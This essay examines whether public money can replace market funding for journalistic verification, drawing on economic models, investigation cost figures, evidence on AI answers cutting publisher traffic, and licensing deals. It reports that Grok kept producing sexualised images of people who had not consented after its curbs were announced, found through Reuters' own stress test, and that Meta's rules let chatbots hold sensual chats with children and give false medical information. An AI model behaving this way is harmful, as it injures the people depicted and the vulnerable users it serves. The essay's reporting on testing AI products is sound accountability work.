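# Can Public Funding Replace Market Incentives for Verifying Information?

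## What verification is and who has paid for it

Verification means establishing whether a claim is true, using documents, witnesses, data or tests, before or after someone publishes it. Courts, auditors, scientists and reporters all do it, as do fact-checking organisations, which test claims already in circulation and publish a reasoned verdict. For most of the twentieth century, newspapers' commercial income, chiefly from advertising, paid for much of the checking that the general public saw. That income is shrinking, and governments, charities and legislators have looked to licence fees, grants, tax credits, payments from technology platforms and, most recently, proposed levies on AI companies. AI companies and the governments that regulate them also need checking.

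Some kinds of journalism involve more verification than others. Investigative reporting is original reporting that uncovers matters of public importance that someone would rather keep hidden. James Hamilton, a Stanford economist who analysed 12,000 entries to an American prize for such work, gave almost the same definition in an interview with Schiffrin (2017), *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting*, and said the average entry took six months to produce. In a recent example, Jeff Horwitz of the news agency Reuters used unpublished company documents to show that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children, work that won a Pulitzer Prize (Ax, 2026, *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations*).

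Fact-checkers can work entirely from public material. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, traced a widely shared picture of a broken aircraft window to an AI image generator. Routine news relays what happened or what somebody announced, such as a council vote, a match or a product launch. Reporters at The Squamish Chief, a community paper in British Columbia, cover council, sport, arts and the school board, sometimes within a single day, which leaves little time to check more than names and quotations. A technology company's statement that it has fixed its product normally reaches the public as routine news.

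### One claim about an AI product

In January 2026 X, Elon Musk's social media company, announced new curbs on the chatbot Grok after worldwide anger over sexualised images that Grok had made of real people without their consent. Officials generally applauded. Repeating the announcement took newsrooms a few minutes, but finding out whether the curbs worked took much longer. That work began with reporters who knew the product well enough to doubt that a change to public posts on X would also change what the chatbot did in private. Reporters don't bill separately for noticing such things. It is part of the job they are paid a salary to do, which involves following a company for months, including months when they find nothing.

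The next step was to gather evidence. For Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to alter them, often stating that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 later that month. Because the reporters used their own pictures, the test harmed no outsiders. They also ran the same or nearly the same requests through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which refused, so Grok's results were hard to excuse as a limit of the technology. X's claim was partly right, since Grok's public account no longer produced the earlier flood of images. The test required little money but many days of staff time, and it needed people who could design a fair trial and knew the law on such images.

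Verification can also produce a favourable result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public radio network NPR and researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives to popular AI products. The chatbots did well, although some AI summaries above search results warranted more caution. A test like this costs the same whatever the result, but a newsroom that depends on attention has less to gain from a reassuring one.

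People whom readers rarely see check an article before publication. A fact-checker compares the draft with the notes and documents. Editors decide whether the evidence supports the headline, and a lawyer looks for sentences that the newsroom could not defend in court. Someone also has to send the findings to the company they concern and wait for a response. Reuters sent detailed questions to X and xAI, the Musk company that develops Grok, and xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

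Publication is the cheapest step because a finished article costs almost nothing to copy. It is also the step where publishers lose income. An AI answer, which an AI system writes from other people's published work, can spare the user a visit to the source. UK Parliament's *The future of news* had already raised this risk.

Fact-checkers also have to deal with challenges after they publish. In August 2026 Full Fact reported finding 39 major errors over five months of putting claims it was checking to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for software developers. OpenAI also said that this channel did not reproduce what ordinary ChatGPT users see, and that supplying links to social media posts instead of the original images or videos affected the results. Full Fact printed these objections and explained that it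 could not tell which model version the public apps were running. Google's objection has some force, since two of the three Gemini models came from an older generation. The figure of 39 is also a count, not an error rate. Answering objections like these takes staff who understand how the products work and remain available after publication.

### What the work costs

Lam Thuy Vo, a data journalist, kept an unusually complete bill. Vo (2022), in *Quantifying the I-Team opportunity gap*, added up a year-long investigation that she carried out on a fellowship from Type Investigations, a non-profit newsroom:

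| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Stipend for half of the reporter's working week | $20,000.00 |
| 24 public records requests | $556.20 |
| One reporting trip | $1,104.20 |
| A day's access to a legal and news database (estimate) | $50.00 |
| Notebooks | $29.00 |
| **Total** | **$21,739.40** |

One person's time makes up more than nine-tenths of the bill, and the total is still too low. Vo earned the larger share of her income from a part-time teaching job. A conference where she was speaking gave her free lodging, which she valued at $750 to $1,000. The total excludes pay for the five other people who worked on the story, including a full-time editor who met with her weekly and a fact-checker who spent two weeks going back and forth over the text.

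Newspapers that count staff time report higher figures. Hamilton put the cost of six months' reporting for a 2008 series in North Carolina's *News and Observer*, ten articles on the state's failing probation system, at $216,500. *The Post and Courier* in South Carolina printed a "What it cost" box with each story in its anti-corruption project "Uncovered", and the first story cost $38,000, according to Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading*. The Post and Courier's *A year of Uncovered. 10 things we learned* reports that the project grew to 18 news organisations over a year, and that they went through more than 53,600 documents and interviewed more than 560 people. LION Publishers' *Investigative reporting on a shoestring budget* mentions one story that took a group of journalists two years and $750,000.

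AI is speeding up one of these steps, searching documents. Eight winners and finalists in the 2026 Pulitzer Prizes disclosed that they had used AI, a record, and entrants used it mainly to search large sets of documents, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners*. The Associated Press, for instance, used it to search tens of thousands of leaked files on Chinese surveillance technology, but somebody still had to obtain the files. The hours spent winning a source's trust or arguing with an agency that refuses a records request have not fallen in the same way.

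Legal costs may well be rising. Emma Tucker, editor-in-chief of *The Wall Street Journal*, said the paper's story linking Donald Trump to a birthday book for the financier Jeffrey Epstein involved at least 20 people, including lawyers and a standards editor, and took well over six months. Tobitt (2026), in *Wall Street Journal story on Trump and Epstein took six months*, also reports her complaint that legal threats increasingly arrive before publication, so reporters spend their days with lawyers instead of reporting. Trump sued for $10 billion. A judge dismissed the case in April 2026, and Trump's lawyers refiled it in May, according to Poynter, an American journalism institute.

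A large newspaper can absorb this, and a small one may not be able to. In Estonia, a claimant demanded more than €400,000 from the publisher Delfi and its reporter after an investigation into a political donor. Delfi won in the first court, but the appeal is still open. A scheme called Reporters Shield paid for the defence, as described in Editor and Publisher's *Your reporting is solid. Can you afford to defend it?*

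### Who has paid

Verified information comes close to what economists call a public good, because one person can use it without using it up and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. The *News and Observer* series changed how North Carolina ran probation, and the benefits spread across the state, yet only 6 per cent of the state's households paid for the printed paper. The usual conclusion is that consumers and governments free ride on such work, and the market supplies too little of it. Joseph Stiglitz, Daron Acemoglu and nine other economists and policy specialists set out this argument in the High-Level Panel on Public Interest Media's *The Economic Imperative of Investing in Public Interest Media* (2025).

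Some verification has happened anyway, because various people had their own reasons to pay for it. Hamilton lists five: readers pay for news, advertisers pay for readers' attention, parties want votes, non-profits want to change how people think, and some people like to talk. The list omits taxes and licence fees, although public funding also has a long history. The United States gave newspapers cheap postage from 1792, and British households have paid a licence fee for broadcasting since the 1920s.

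Advertising was the most important source of money for verification at newspapers. It worked through a cross-subsidy, in which profits from one activity pay for unprofitable work elsewhere. Readers bought the paper for the football results or the job advertisements, and car dealers bought space to reach those readers. The publisher kept most of the surplus and spent some of it on a courthouse reporter, whom neither the dealers nor most readers would have hired. This unplanned arrangement suited papers with large circulations best, since they could spread the fixed cost of an investigation over many readers, and Hamilton found that investigative work was concentrated at those papers. Advertisers could also put pressure on papers, and the economists' panel concedes that the model always created difficulties for editorial independence.

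The arrangement broke down as classified advertising moved to specialised websites and much of the rest went to search engines and social networks, which could sell the same readers' attention without employing reporters. Subscriptions have replaced part of the lost revenue, mostly at titles with a large or well-off readership, and donations have replaced another part. *The Post and Courier* raised more than $1 million from donors in 100 days. The Pulitzer Center (2026), an American non-profit that funds reporting, offers eight to ten journalists up to $25,000 each over ten months to investigate AI systems, with money from the MacArthur and Ford foundations, among others.

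Each of these payers could use the money to influence reporting. Capture occurs when a payer or regulator gains influence over what newsrooms report, through threats, rewards or the recipient's self-censorship. For example, an editor might shelve a story about a minister in the month before the ministry renews the newsroom's grant, even if nobody from the ministry called. The payer can also be a private company. The UK Parliament inquiry thought it conceivable that technology firms might come to exert extensive financial influence over some news outlets. The usual safeguard is an arm's-length body, an organisation that distributes money under fixed rules so that the payer does not choose the recipients. For instance, a parliament might vote a yearly sum and leave an independent board to divide it according to how many reporters each newsroom employs.

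Public money can also be wasted without corrupting anyone. Additionality is the share of funded work that newsrooms would not have done without the funding. If a fund pays for ten investigations and newsrooms would have done six of them anyway, additionality is 40 per cent. Crowding out occurs when publicly funded provision reduces private provision, as when a public broadcaster's free local website draws away so many subscribers that the town's newspaper dismisses its council reporter.

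### Three questions for any way of paying

We can assess any method of funding, whether a licence fee, a foundation grant or a levy on AI companies, by asking how much money it brings in and for how long, who can influence the reporting, and what changed as a result.

A grant's duration matters as much as its size. Investigations entered for prizes take six months on average, and lawsuits can outlast the reporting, so a one-year grant may run out while the newsroom is still defending the story. The Pulitzer Center fellowship allots at most $20,000 of its $25,000 to reporting, less than a tenth of what the *News and Observer* series cost. That can fund one reporter for one project, but not a team that monitors an AI company year after year.

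A funder's influence over a newsroom depends on who sets the total, who picks the recipients and who can stop the payments. In reporting on AI, the two richest funders, governments and AI companies, are also the subjects of the coverage. Money from either one therefore needs stronger safeguards against influence than the same sum in advertising from a car dealer did.

Results are the hardest to establish. Measuring them means subtracting the work that newsrooms would have done anyway and the private reporting that the scheme drove out, and few funders can observe either directly. Good work also does not reliably lead to consequences. Of the prize entries that Hamilton studied, nearly 15 per cent reported that others had opened investigations, 6 per cent reported a resignation, and only slightly more than 1 per cent reported a new law. A funder who looked only for new laws would therefore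 judge almost all of this work a failure. Jobs and articles are easier to count, but a newsroom can raise both numbers with routine news without checking anything difficult.

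## Why the market underpays for verified information, and what AI changes

Like newspapers, traders in financial markets find it hard to keep the benefit of facts they pay for. Economists analyzed the traders' case first. In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, described a market with one safe asset and one risky one. A trader can spend money to learn something about what the risky asset will pay, or can spend nothing and watch its price.

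Suppose a trader pays $10,000 for research and learns that a share selling at $10 is worth $12. If she can buy 20,000 shares at an average of $11, she makes $20,000, which more than covers the research. But her buying pushes the price up, and anyone watching the price can infer that somebody has good news. The more traders do research, the more closely the price follows the facts, and the less each of them earns from knowing the facts early. At the extreme, the price jumps to $12 on her first order and she loses the $10,000 she spent. Nobody would pay for research in such a market. But if nobody did any, the price would not reflect the facts, and a single well-informed trader could make a great deal of money, so that situation would not last either. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that when information costs money, prices can never reflect all of it, because the people who do the research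 would then earn nothing from it.

The same conflict arises in news. A report earns money from the readers who come to it, and any technology that passes on its contents more efficiently gives them less reason to come. Newspapers long faced a mild form of this problem because rivals and broadcasters repeated their stories, usually late and without the detail. An AI assistant can restate a report immediately, at any length the reader wants, and then answer follow-up questions. However, Grossman and Stiglitz did not try to measure what society gains from information, so they explain why people who gather it are underpaid but not how much gathering would be enough.

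### A model with AI in it

Stiglitz returned to the problem more than forty years later with Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a doctoral student at Columbia University. In an interview for *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade* (Gioino, 2026), he described the new work as an extension of the 1980 paper to AI.

In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) model information producers, including newspapers, broadcasters, specialist journals and websites. Producers can publish true or false material, all of which enters a common stock that anyone can draw on and that loses value as the world changes. They earn money only from advertisers, who pay for the time visitors spend with them, and not from subscriptions.

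Informed consumers recognise false stories without effort and spend no time on them, while uninformed consumers cannot tell which stories are false and spread their time over all of them. A true story therefore attracts both groups. A false one attracts only the uninformed but costs less to make.

Whether falsehood pays depends mainly on ω, the share of consumers who can tell true from false, and θ, the cost of a falsehood as a fraction of the cost of a truth. If consumers who can tell and those who can't value new information equally, the paper's condition is that producers publish only truth when ω + θ is greater than 1. For example, if 60 per cent of consumers can tell and a falsehood costs half as much as a truth, the sum is 1.1 and producers publish nothing false. But a modest further fall in the cost of a falsehood can make most of what they publish false. With the value used in the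 paper's diagrams for how attention responds to new material, the false share is still zero when a falsehood costs 40 per cent as much as a truth, but it is 59 per cent when the cost is 30 per cent and 86 per cent when it is 20 per cent.

AI enters through four channels.

| Channel | What AI changes | Likely effect on true information |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (γ) | People find, process and pass on information faster | Unclear, since producing it gets cheaper but having it first is worth less |
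| Visits (λ) | AI answers take time that people would have spent with producers | Less of it |
| Relative cost of falsehood (θ) | Plausible falsehoods become much cheaper | Less of it, and a larger false share |
| Ability to tell true from false (ω) | AI helps both deceivers and checkers | Probably less of it, in the authors' judgement |

The second channel matters most for newsrooms, and it needs no falsehood at all to do damage. In a market where everyone tells the truth, the flow of new information is

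[(1 − λ) × v / c]^(1/(ε − σ))

where λ is the share of people's information time that intermediaries take, v is the value people put on new information, c sets the cost of producing it, and ε and σ describe how quickly costs rise and attention flags as output grows. In the authors' diagrams the exponent works out at 1. Intermediaries that take 30 per cent of people's time then reduce the flow by 30 per cent, before any knock-on effects.

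Reporters build on earlier reporting, so a smaller stock of it makes the next story more expensive to produce. Solving the model with the numbers from the paper's diagrams gives a stock about a fifth smaller when the intermediaries' share rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Beyond roughly 50 per cent, the stock can settle only at zero, which the paper calls information collapse. These numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data, so the 50 per cent threshold is not a forecast. The shape of the curve is more useful. The stock declines gradually at first and then rapidly, and a large temporary loss can become permanent. If that is right, keeping a newsroom open costs less than rebuilding one.

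The first channel makes it harder to judge whether people end up worse off. When AI makes information easier to reach, each person at first accesses a larger part of the stock, but then producers cut back and the stock shrinks. People may end up knowing more than they did at the start, or less. A survey of users in the early years would record only the initial gain.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet limit their pessimistic result to the case without adequate regulation, by which they mean accountability for what people publish, content moderation and intellectual property protection. In their model, making AI companies pay for what they reuse would return some of the income lost through λ, and liability for deception would raise θ. But the model contains no such rules, so it cannot show how strict they would have to be. They also conjecture that competition among AI companies could make the problem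 worse, because a monopoly would have a reason to leave its sources enough income to keep working, whereas competing companies might each take what they could.

Wei Li, an economist at the University of British Columbia, identified the same gap in a comment on the paper, *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”* (2025). Li argued that without even rough estimates of the main quantities, readers cannot tell how large the effects are or which channel matters most. Li also asked for a threshold separating two opposite effects of an intermediary, which can take readers from a publisher but can also bring it readers who would never have found it. Li suggested treating verified and unverified sources separately, by sending more traffic and credit to verified sources and making deception more costly for unverified ones.

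The model leaves out two things that seem to matter as much as the missing estimates: reputation and loyal subscribers. Its producers lose nothing tomorrow by lying today, whereas a newspaper depends on its reputation. The paper acknowledges this and cites a field experiment in which worry about AI-made misinformation lowered trust in news generally but raised demand for the most trusted outlets. A newspaper with loyal subscribers is also less exposed to lost visits than the model's producers are. Established newspapers could therefore fare better than the model implies, but neither factor helps a young or local newsroom much.

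Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2026) have since argued in *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* that AI answers draw on human reporting, so both can decline together. This can happen once an AI system is good enough to take reporters' audience, even if it still can't do their original work. They want AI companies to compensate the producers whose work the companies use, and they want independent institutions to distribute money from digital taxes to high-quality media. In an interview for Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz placed the present day in the mixed case, with plenty of good information and plenty of garbage, while Ventura-Bolet was more worried about where things were heading.

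### One investigation, before and after

In a hypothetical example of the second channel, a newsroom spends $100,000 on an investigation that attracts 200,000 visits, each worth $0.60 in advertising.

| | Before AI answers | After AI answers take 30% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Visits | 200,000 | 140,000 |
| Income | $120,000 | $84,000 |
| Result | $20,000 surplus | $16,000 loss |

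An editor who has to cover costs runs the story in the first case and drops it in the second. The people it would have protected then lose the full benefit they would have received in the first case, because the value of discovering, say, that a medical chatbot gives dangerous doses doesn't depend on how many people click on the article. The story breaks even if it loses 16.7 per cent of its visits, which cuts its revenue from $120,000 to $100,000. Beyond that, it needs a subsidy. At a 30 per cent loss, $16,000 covers the shortfall, so a funder gets a $100,000 investigation for less than a sixth of its cost.

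That bargain depends on the funder knowing which stories would be dropped without support. Suppose a newsroom plans ten investigations at $100,000 each. Before AI answers, three of them, like the one above, would have earned $120,000 each, and the other seven $200,000 each. After a 30 per cent loss, the three bring in $84,000 each, which is $16,000 short of their cost, while the seven still bring in $140,000 each and go ahead unaided. A funder who knew this would spend $48,000 on the three. If the funder couldn't tell them apart and paid $16,000 towards every investigation, the same three stories would take $160,000, or about $53,000 each. Additionality, the share of funded investigations that would not have gone ahead otherwise, would be 30 per cent.

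Asking the newsroom which projects need a grant doesn't solve the problem, since every editor has a reason to say that all of them do. The editor may not know, because it is hard to predict traffic for a story that will take six months to report. If only one of the ten projects needed its grant, the funder would be paying $160,000 to save one story, more than it would cost to commission it. But commissioning lets the funder choose what reporters investigate, which an arm's-length body exists to prevent. Reducing waste therefore means giving the funder more control. The wasted money does at least stay in the newsroom, which may or may not spend it on more reporting.

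### What the lost work is worth

How much waste is tolerable depends on how much good an investigation does. James Hamilton tried to estimate that good in dollars in his book *Democracy's Detectives*, and he described one case in the journalism magazine Nieman Reports. In 1998 *The Washington Post* published a series showing that police in Washington, D.C., shot and killed more people per resident than police in other large American cities. At least nine people worked on it over about eight months, and Hamilton put the cost at $487,000 in 2013 prices. The police chief tightened the rules on firing at cars and added 100,000 hours of training. Fatal police shootings fell from twelve in 1998 to four in 1999.

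Hamilton valued each of the eight deaths avoided at $9.2 million, the figure American regulators use, which economists derive from the extra pay workers demand for riskier jobs. He subtracted $4.2 million for the training from the $73.6 million total, divided the result by the cost of the series, and calculated more than $140 of public benefit for every dollar the *Post* spent, in the first year alone.

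The calculation credits the series with all of the improvement, which is generous because shootings had surged beforehand and surges often subside on their own. Even if the series accounted for only two of the eight lives, the benefit was still about $29 per dollar, and a single life would have covered the cost of the reporting and the training together. Hamilton told Schiffrin that the return on the *News and Observer* series on probation was $287 per dollar in the first full year of reform. If the paper had kept a tenth of that, it could nearly have doubled its newsroom.

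A bigger weakness is that Hamilton picked successes. The *Post* series won a Pulitzer, and most investigations change no law and save no identifiable life. But if one investigation in a hundred did as well as the probation series and the other ninety-nine, at the same cost, did no good, the average return would still be $2.87 per dollar. Hamilton's account of Pat Stith, an investigative reporter in North Carolina for nearly 36 years, suggests that the odds of success also depend on who does the work. About one in ten of Stith's more than 300 investigations led to a new state law, compared with roughly one in a hundred of the prize entries. Hamilton presumably chose Stith because his career was exceptional, but that one career does support paying people to stay on a subject.

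Hamilton gave ProMarket, an economics publication, another example of reporting whose benefits did not go to the newsroom. After a Los Angeles television station exposed dirty restaurants, the county made restaurants display hygiene grades, and hospital admissions for stomach complaints fell.

A second kind of estimate avoids the problem of picking winners, because it measures what happens when a whole newspaper disappears. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness*, found that American local governments' borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after a local paper closed, or about $650,000 per bond issue. These governments also paid higher wages, ran larger deficits and more often used costly methods of financing, such as selling bonds through a negotiated deal instead of an open auction. The economists interpret this as lenders charging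 more when nobody is watching local government.

Local decline could produce the same pattern, because a failing economy might both close the paper and worry lenders. The researchers compared each county that lost a paper with a similar one that did not, using bonds issued between 1999 and 2015. The slides of Gao, Lee and Murphy (2018) report the largest effect in counties that already had few papers. According to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, they also used the staggered arrival of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, as a source of closures unrelated to a county's finances. They conclude that the effect is causal, and their design gives good grounds for that. The $1.1 billion figure has weaker support because it is a campaign group's extrapolation, and any such total assumes that the effect seen after closures occurs wherever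 coverage is thin.

Brookings, the Washington research institute that hosted the paper's presentation, also reported its finding that online media had not made up for the lost papers. This matters for AI because its answers about a council meeting depend on somebody having covered it. The economists could measure the damage because bond investors priced in the lack of scrutiny of county governments, but it is hard to think of a market price that would move in the same way if reporters stopped testing chatbots.

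### What AI answers do to traffic

The best evidence on visits comes from a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension changed nothing for one group, while for another it removed Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers that appear among the search results, and moved the other results up to fill the gap.

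An AI Overview appeared on 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people clicked ordinary results an average of 0.61 times when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 times when it did not, a reduction of 38 per cent. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the paper's June revision raises this to 39.8 per cent. People did not search more to compensate. They clicked on advertisements as often as before, so Google kept its paid clicks while other sites lost visits.

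Users also did not seem to miss the overviews, since those who never saw them rated their searches just as highly. A later summary by Agarwal and Sen, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, adds that people who clicked through after seeing an overview stayed no longer on the page than others. This is evidence against the hope that publishers would get fewer but more engaged visitors. Users' reports over two weeks show little sign of the efficiency gain that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet set against lost income.

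The figure may not apply to newspapers, because the experiment covered every kind of website, excluded phones, and relied on people who take paid surveys. A third group, which the extension sent to Google's fully conversational AI Mode, clicked even less, but so many of its members quit or got around the extension that the comparison is weak evidence.

The 38 per cent also applies only to searches that trigger an overview. Spread over all searches, the loss is about 16 per cent, assuming that searches with and without overviews would otherwise lead to similar numbers of clicks. The invented investigation breaks even at a 16.7 per cent loss, so it would just cover its costs even if all its readers came from Google. If 40 per cent of them did, it would lose about 6 per cent of its visits. AI Overviews alone would therefore not make that story unprofitable at a typical newsroom. The 30 per cent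 loss describes a newsroom that relies heavily on search and whose readers have also begun taking their questions to chatbots. *Revealed* (2026), from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, cites publishers' forecast of a 43 per cent fall in search traffic within three years. A newsroom that gets 40 per cent of its visits from search would then lose 17 per cent of all its visits, just past the break-even point.

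Observational figures vary widely. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches with an AI Overview and 15 per cent of those without, according to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*. Google called the method unrepresentative. People may also have been less likely to click on the searches that get an AI Overview even without one, and only an experiment can rule that out. Digiday reports that among 19 member companies of Digital Content Next, an American publishers' association, the median fall in visits from Google search in May and June 2025 was 10 per cent on the year before, and 7 per cent for the news brands among them. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites an estimate by the data company Similarweb that search traffic worldwide fell 15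 per cent in a year.

News may be better protected from AI answers than other publishing is, for now. MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows* reports a Define Media Group analysis in which clicks from ordinary search results fell 42 per cent after Google expanded AI Overviews in May 2025, while publishers' traffic from breaking news grew 103 per cent between November 2024 and early 2026. Google often answers searches about recent events with links to news stories. Wars and other major events also raised traffic, so the growth may not last. An investigation benefits from these links in the week it appears. After that, people use it as reference material to answer their questions, and an AI answer can easily replace it.

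These measurements cover lost clicks, but not lost revenue or jobs. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet write that many producers have closed or shrunk in recent years, but newspapers were closing long before AI answers existed, as the bond study shows. An editor who lets a reporter go in 2026 may be reacting to lost search traffic, a weak advertising market or an owner's debts. Separating these causes would require something like the Craigslist comparison, using otherwise similar newsrooms that differed in how much they depended on search. Job losses from AI answers are a reasonable inference from the traffic figures, but the size of the effect is unknown.

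### Who gets the licensing money

Some AI companies pay for journalism. OpenAI has a content agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, and Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* lists the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* among the outlets with licensing agreements. The parties rarely publish the terms, so it is difficult to establish how much the deals pay.

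The invented investigation lost 60,000 visits and ended $16,000 short, so a licence would have to bring in about 27 cents for each lost visit to cover the gap, a little under half of what the visit used to earn. The form of the payment also matters. If an AI company pays a publisher a fixed yearly sum, the investigation still costs $100,000 and earns $84,000, so an owner interested only in profit would take the fee and drop the story. The fee saves the story only if it rises when the AI company uses the work, or if the owner wants to do such work anyway and lacked the cash.

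Payment by use has begun to appear. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has stopped charging AI companies for each page they copy and moved to paying publishers for each citation. This comes closer to rewarding the individual story, but it would reward whichever version the AI system cites, which may be another outlet's rewrite rather than the original.

To find out which outlets AI systems cite, IPPR put 100 randomly generated news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, with personalisation switched off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the questions. ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58 per cent of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4 per cent, the *Sun* in 1 per cent and the *Daily Mail* in none. On average, 34 per cent of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single news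 brand (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*).

The BBC, which has tried to stop AI companies from using its content, did not appear in ChatGPT or Gemini. Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5 per cent of questions, and Perplexity used it for 36 per cent despite the BBC's attempts to block it. British households have therefore paid for verification that users of the country's most popular AI tool do not see.

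IPPR lists licensing among the reasons for the pattern, but the test can't show how much licensing explains, because nobody compared the same outlet with and without a deal. The *Guardian* was also the most common source on Google's Gemini, appearing in 53 per cent of answers. Yet OpenAI told City AM (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*) that it was the only major AI company with partnerships with leading British publishers. If so, a licence doesn't explain the *Guardian*'s lead on Gemini, and the newspaper's free, well-indexed website may explain as much of the pattern as any contract. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and respects the wishes of publishers that opt out.

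Money that follows citations or bargaining power will go mostly to large titles. This is less perverse than it sounds for investigative reporting, which has always been concentrated at papers with large circulations. Local papers are in a much weaker position because an AI company can do without any one of them. Ventura-Bolet makes the same point about small publishers in the Ethosfera interview. Opting out doesn't bring in any money either. Google is testing controls in Britain that let publishers keep their pages out of its AI features, but according to Stronach, in *Study*, the competition lawyer Tim Cowen objected that these come with no means of getting paid. IPPR wants collective licences that cover many publishers at once. In some places legislators have gone further, passing laws that compel platforms to pay for news and proposing statutory payments by AI companies.

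Licensing also exposes a newsroom to capture, since the AI company it ought to be examining decides whether to renew the deal.

### Whether AI pays for some of its own damage

The pessimistic argument assumes that the cost of an investigation stays constant, but AI is lowering it. Hamilton was already hopeful in 2017 that data and algorithms would make stories cheaper to find. The 1980 model supports this hope, because in it prices become more informative when information costs less, even though everyone can still read the prices for free.

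The hypothetical investigation is $16,000 short, so it can go ahead if AI cuts its cost by 16 per cent. If reading and searching documents takes up a third of the budget and AI halves the time, the newsroom saves nearly $17,000 and needs no subsidy. If documents take up a quarter, it saves $12,500 and is still $3,500 short. Newsrooms that work mainly from large sets of records could well come out ahead. Those that spend most of their money persuading frightened employees to talk, or answering lawyers' letters, will save much less, and they do some of the reporting that powerful companies most want to stop.

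AI also cuts the cost of producing false information, and by more than it cuts the cost of producing verified information. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argued in 2026 that AI saves the most on low-quality material, because careful work still needs original investigation and somebody to take responsibility for it. This affects fact-checking organisations most, because their workload depends on how many false claims other people make. If AI halves the cost of checking a claim but triples the number of claims worth checking, the total cost of checking rises by half.

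Ventura-Bolet described one possible solution, in which everyone has an unbiased personal AI agent that reads whatever its user reads. Such agents seem more plausible now than when the two economists wrote their model, and they could raise the share of people who can tell true from false, perhaps by a lot. They could probably also repeat a test like Reuters' trial of Grok for very little money. But an agent can only check a claim against what it can find, and some of the most important facts about a company are unpublished. An agent reading the web could not have found the internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz obtained.

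## What reporters and fact-checkers contribute to overseeing AI

AI companies publish a good deal about their own products, including test results and, in 2026, accounts of some accidents. Regulators can demand documents by law. Independent evaluators can study a model or a company's internal records if the company lets them. Reporters and fact-checkers have neither legal powers nor company access, so they work from documents that insiders leak and products that anyone can test.

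### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 several senior staff left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and said almost nothing about why. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the American news site Vox, found one reason for their silence in the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. Anyone who signed it promised never to criticise the company again, and even admitting that the promise existed broke it, according to extracts from her stories in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Staff who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

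Piper then obtained hundreds more documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. The signatures didn't prove that they had read the clause, but they made the first explanation harder to accept. In two cases OpenAI had given people seven days to make a decision that could involve millions of dollars. When one former employee refused to sign and looked for a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that it could prevent him from selling it. OpenAI then told Vox that it was rewriting its documents and releasing former staff from the harshest terms.

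Six weeks later, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to the authorities. *The Washington Post* first reported the complaint, according to AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley raised the matter in a letter to OpenAI, citing the *Post* on the complaint and a press article on rushed safety testing of the GPT-4o model. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams (Press Herald, 2024).

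Vox deserves most of the credit for the change in OpenAI's exit contracts. The whistleblowers filed the SEC complaint and might have done so without Vox's reporting. The SEC could have asked OpenAI for the contracts at any time, but regulators often learn of such agreements from the people who signed them, and these people had promised not to mention them. Vox paid Piper's salary, and philanthropic grants partly funded the section she wrote for.

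### Meta's chatbot rules

Jeff Horwitz's Pulitzer-winning reporting on Meta also began with an internal document. *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025) describes rules that let Meta's chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children and offer false medical information. On the same day, Horwitz published the story of a man with a cognitive impairment who died while travelling to meet a chatbot character he believed was real (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*).

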